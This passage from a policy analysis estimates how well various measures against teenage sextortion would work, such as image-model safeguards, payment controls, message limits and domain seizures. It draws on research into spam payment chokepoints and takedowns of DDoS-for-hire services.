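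Displacement is likely when offenders have a strong motive, know an alternative, and have another opportunity close at hand. People who offend for money tend to look for something that pays as well, and career criminals will learn new skills to get it. Casual offenders more often give up. When Sweden introduced new identity checks, cheque fraud fell sharply, and researchers found no sign that the fraudsters had moved to other crimes.

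Financial extorters meet all three conditions, which supports the 50% to 80% substitution rates assumed for them so far. Acquaintances who act on impulse are more like the casual offenders, so a lower rate is plausible for them.

### Why a few banks held up the spam trade

Around 2010, computer scientists ordered medicines, imitation watches and pirated software from websites advertised in spam and traced what each seller depended on. Thousands of companies could host such a site, and a new web address often cost less than a dollar. But three banks handled the payments for more than 95% of the goods. Opening a new card-payment account took at least five days and often weeks. Four months later, many sellers still used the same bank, and most of those that had switched were using another in the same small group.

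Manufacturers then began buying from the sellers and reporting the receiving accounts to the card networks, and nearly all of those accounts disappeared within 30 days. Losing an account alone rarely put a seller out of business. The researchers' next purchase from the seller failed in 21% of the 48 cases where an account closed after a complaint, and in 18% of the 185 cases where one disappeared without a complaint. The main difference was that 69% of the sellers with complaints moved to a new bank, compared with 45% of the others.

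The results were better for pirated software, where purchases failed after six of 16 complaints. One manufacturer had pursued every seller and each new account they opened, and several sellers closed. The sample is small, but persistence seems to have mattered as much as the choice of target.

The sellers' countermeasures were expensive. Some began asking new customers for photo identification to keep investigators out, and one promoter complained that only about 10% of his orders still went through. Others disguised their sales under false business categories, and the share of medicine payments labeled this way rose from about 10% to nearly 70%. Some tried Bitcoin and other alternatives to cards, but these apparently failed because buyers wanted to use their cards.

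### Attack services that came back

A second, closer comparison to nudify services is denial-of-service sites, where customers pay for an attack that floods someone's internet connection with traffic until it stops working. These sites are cheap, need no skill and attract many teenagers. They used some of the same suppliers as nudify services, including Cloudflare and the domain company Namecheap.

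In 2015 PayPal closed accounts that researchers had linked to these sites. Among 23 services the researchers watched, an account's average life fell from about eight days to three, and seven services shut down. *Booted*, by Brunt, Pandey and McCoy, analysed leaked records from a seller that had earned more than $597,000 in two years. Its income fell from over $42,000 a month to just over $20,000 after PayPal acted, according to the payments news site PYMNTS. Most of the surviving services added Bitcoin or other ways to pay, but many kept opening new PayPal accounts even after losing money in old ones, which suggests that customers strongly preferred PayPal.

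Seizing web addresses had a shorter effect. American authorities seized 15 of them in December 2018. One of the services had registered a spare address that June, and within three days of the seizure the spare was among the world's million most visited sites, according to *DDoS Hide & Seek* (2019).

*Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) examines a larger operation, in which the FBI seized the addresses of the 48 largest services in December 2022. Of these, 25 returned, half of them within 19 hours, but their new addresses drew 80% to 90% fewer visits than the old ones. Attacks worldwide fell by 20% to 40% for at most about six weeks, and part of the fall may have been the usual Christmas dip. The researchers think new sellers may have taken over the demand. A second wave in May 2023 closed 11 services, all of which came back.

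The second wave probably did worse because the first had already driven out the least committed operators. Repeatedly blocking sextortion offenders should become less effective in the same way, because those who remain after the first block will be harder to stop.

From December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency spent a few thousand pounds on search advertisements warning people who looked for denial-of-service attacks for hire that the attacks were illegal. Attacks on British targets stopped growing for about six months while those on other countries kept rising, but the effect faded soon after the advertisements ended. Similar warnings might deter a teenager searching for a nudify service, but would probably do less to deter an extorter, who already knows that blackmail is a crime.

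### Does sextortion have a chokepoint that would hold?

Cutting spammers off from their banks kept working because few banks would accept them, new accounts took a long time to get, and buyers would not change how they paid. The campaign against pirated software also pursued every seller relentlessly. Sextortion offenders' own suppliers mostly don't meet these conditions, because websites, model files and accounts are easy to replace.

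Offenders have more trouble replacing the things their victims use. An extorter needs a platform with teenagers on it. In the Australian Institute of Criminology survey, half of the victims who knew the offender only online had met him on Snapchat, and 23% on Instagram. Half of these victims were also asked to move to another platform, most often Snapchat or Instagram, followed by WhatsApp. Nearly all teenagers' phones run software from Apple or Google. The spam sellers had a similar constraint, because they could choose their bank but had to accept the payment cards their customers already had.

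Measures on the victim's side should therefore have lower substitution rates than measures against the offender's tools. This argument is only by analogy, and it weakens as images become easier to fabricate, because an offender with a public photograph needs less from the victim's phone. Measures against payment fall in between, because offenders depend on methods that a teenager can use, but there are several of these, and gift cards are sold almost everywhere.

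Payment controls also have the advantage of reducing offenders' reward, which blocks on fabrication leave intact. According to *All the Pieces Matter!* (2026), a study of fraud on an underground forum, earlier research found that interventions are particularly likely to displace crime when they change offenders' behaviour without reducing their incentives.

### The measures side by side

In the table, "measured" means the number comes from a survey, test or set of reports, "inferred" means it follows from such numbers or from how the measure works, and "unknown" means no evidence supports even a rough figure. Coverage refers to teenagers.

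| Measure | Coverage | Block rate | Substitution | Harm that remains | Cost to lawful users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards in company-run image models | At most 4% to 17% (inferred) | 100% of blunt requests at three chatbots, none for nudity (measured) | Unknown | Threats with real images and with fakes from other software (inferred) | Refusal of some harmless edits (inferred) |
| Cutting off nudify services | At most 10% to 40% (inferred) | Unknown | Unknown | Same as for image models (inferred) | Suppliers may also drop lawful adult businesses (inferred) |
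| Limits on strangers' messages | 59% (inferred) | Unknown | Unknown | Threats from people the victim knows (inferred) | Teenagers find it harder to make friends online (inferred) |
| Blocking nude images on phones | At most 61% (inferred) | Unknown | Unknown | Threats with fabricated images (inferred) | Age checks for adults, wrongly blocked pictures (inferred) |
| Payment controls | 50.5% face a financial demand, 9.1% send something of value (measured) | Unknown | Unknown | The threat and any release (inferred) | Delayed payments, wrongly closed accounts (inferred) |
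| Removing images | About 25%, in older surveys (measured) | Unknown | Unknown | Fear before release, copies in private messages (inferred) | Removal of some lawful pictures (inferred) |
| Arrests | All cases in principle (inferred) | Perhaps 2% of offenders or fewer (inferred) | Unknown | Everything before the arrest (inferred) | Small (inferred) |

In the Australian survey, strangers made the first contact online with 59% of all victims. An estimated 61% of victims had at some point sent someone an intimate picture. Some of them will have sent it to someone other than the offender, so 61% is the maximum share who sent one to the offender.

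The substitution column has no measured values, and only one row has a measured block rate, so any ranking relies on assumptions for at least two of its three inputs.

The measures also burden different people. Age checks would affect every adult with a phone, while limits on messages mostly affect the teenagers they protect. Pressure on payment companies can also hurt bystanders. Over the past two decades, banks and payment firms have closed the accounts of lawful sex workers and adult businesses, sometimes without warning or a way to appeal. Nudify services are easier to single out than those earlier targets, but a payment company may still drop all adult businesses if that is cheaper.

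### Working the formula

The next table applies the formula to the Australian teenagers, except where it uses the lower shares of fabricated images. The block and substitution rates are assumptions. The last two columns also weight each measure by the share of a case's harm it prevents when it works. A measure that prevents the threat gets a weight of 1. A payment control gets 0.3 because it takes effect after the victim has received the threat.

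| Measure | Coverage | Block rate | Substitution | Cases prevented per 100 | Weight | Harm prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block on fabrication, Australian share | 0.41 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 8.2 | 1 | 8.2% |
| Block on fabrication, middle estimate | 0.20 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 4.0 | 1 | 4.0% |
| Block on fabrication, share in NCMEC reports | 0.11 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 2.2 | 1 | 2.2% |
| Payment control, every financial demand | 0.505 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 7.6 | 0.3 | 2.3% |
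| Payment control, only victims who sent something | 0.091 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1.4 | 0.3 | 0.4% |
| Limits on strangers' messages | 0.59 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 11.8 | 1 | 11.8% |
| Blocking nude images on phones | 0.61 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 12.2 | 1 | 12.2% |

For the first row, the calculation is 0.41 × 0.5 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.082, or 8.2 cases per 100. Before weighting, a block on fabrication therefore prevents slightly more cases than a payment control, which prevents 7.6. The block prevents more only if fabricated images appear in more than 38% of cases. Only one of the three estimates, the Australian 41%, is above that threshold, and it is probably too high. The result also depends on how many of the blocked fabricators find another way. At 41% coverage, the two measures prevent about the same number of cases if that share is 63% instead of 60%.

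The definition of coverage matters even more for payment controls. The 50.5% figure includes everyone who faced a financial demand, whether or not they paid. It suits a measure that leaves offenders with no account to collect through, because they then can't profit from any of these cases. A bank that stops suspicious transfers can help only victims who try to pay, so its coverage is closer to 9.1%. The earlier estimate of about four cases in 100 used 15%, which is between these two figures.

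The ranking also differs between men and women. In the survey, 79.3% of male victims faced a financial demand, compared with 33.6% of female victims. With the same block and substitution rates, a payment control would prevent 11.9 of every 100 cases against men and 5.0 against women, while a block on fabrication would prevent 7.6 against men and 8.7 against women. Payment controls therefore look better than a fabrication block for boys, who make up most reported victims of financial sextortion, and worse for girls, who more often face demands for images.

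After harm weighting, payment controls fall behind in every row except one, where they roughly match a block on fabrication at 11% coverage. To match the middle estimate for fabrication, stopping a payment would have to remove more than half of the harm in a case (4.0 ÷ 7.6 = 0.53). Blocking the transfer alone probably doesn't remove that much, but it might if someone who knows the crime calls the victim within minutes. The quality of the response can therefore change the ranking as much as the number of payments stopped.

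The two measures on the victim's side prevent the most harm because of their coverage. Limits on strangers' messages would fall below the middle estimate for fabrication only if their block rate were less than 17% at the same substitution rate. That is possible because age checks often fail and offenders easily get teenagers to follow them back.

In the survey, 15.2% of teenagers who usually kept their accounts public had experienced sextortion, compared with 10.4% of those who kept them private. If the setting caused the whole difference, platforms could lower the overall rate from 11.3% to 10.4% by making every account private, which would prevent about 8% of cases. The true effect could be smaller, because careful teenagers may be more likely to choose private accounts, or larger, because some victims may have gone private after the threat. The calculation also assumes that offenders who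 find fewer public accounts don't put more effort into private ones. Even so, a private default would be only a small inconvenience to lawful users, because they can change it.

### Combining measures

If two measures act at different steps and neither affects how well the other works, each case has to get past both. The share they prevent together is:

1 − (1 − first share) × (1 − second share)

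Together, limits on messages and a payment control would then prevent 18.5 cases in 100 (1 − (1 − 0.118) × (1 − 0.076) = 0.185). That is slightly less than the sum of their separate effects, because either measure alone would have stopped a few of the same cases.

The formula fails when a block at one step changes what arrives at the next. Blocks on fabrication and on sending nude images are the clearest example, because each leaves the other route to a picture open. Suppose that 41 of every 100 offenders fabricate an image and 59 persuade the victim to send one. Suppose also that each measure stops half of the attempts on its own route, and that 60% of the offenders it stops try the other route once.

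| Measures in force | Offenders stopped at first | Succeed by the other route | Cases prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block on fabrication only | 20.5 | 12.3 | 8.2 |
| Block on nude images only | 29.5 | 17.7 | 11.8 |
| Both | 50 | 15 | 35 |

Used separately, the two measures prevent a total of 20 cases, and the formula for independent measures predicts 19 when they are combined. Together they prevent 35, because the second block stops half of the offenders who switch routes. The gain would be smaller if offenders who try again are more skilled, as the second round of seizures suggests. If the second block stopped only a quarter of them, the two measures would prevent 27.5 cases, still well above 20. The example leaves out offenders who would turn to stolen files, ordinary editing software or a bluff with no image.

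In the first row of the table, a block on fabrication alone sends 12.3 offenders back to obtaining real images, which raises the number of victims who have sent a real picture by about a fifth, from 59 to 71.3. If a case with a real image does more than 1.67 times as much harm as one with a fake, the block would increase total harm, since 0.6 × 1.67 = 1. Nobody has compared the two kinds of harm well enough to rule this out. The 60% switching rate is probably too high here, because an offender sending out hundreds of fakes may not want to spend time on the conversation needed to get a real picture. But the risk is a good reason to introduce protection on phones and platforms alongside safeguards in image models. Ding and colleagues call for research on this kind of ripple effect between technologies.

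Other pairs of measures overlap. For example, removing accounts that message hundreds of strangers and limiting those messages both affect the least careful offenders. If each stops half of all cases independently, together they stop 75%, but if they stop the same half, the second adds nothing. Platforms could measure the overlap by introducing one measure before the other in some regions and comparing the number of threats.

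Even a good combination of these measures would miss most threats from people the victim knows. About a third of the Australian victims (75 of 220) had met the offender in person. In the New Zealand court cases analysed in *Crime script analysis for adult image-based sexual abuse*, 11 of the 18 offenders committed their offences on a single day, and most already had the images. Limits on contact from strangers and blocks on phones come too late once the offender has the images, and payment controls rarely apply. Removing the images quickly and arresting an offender whom the victim can name should matter much more in these cases than the low figures for strangers suggest.
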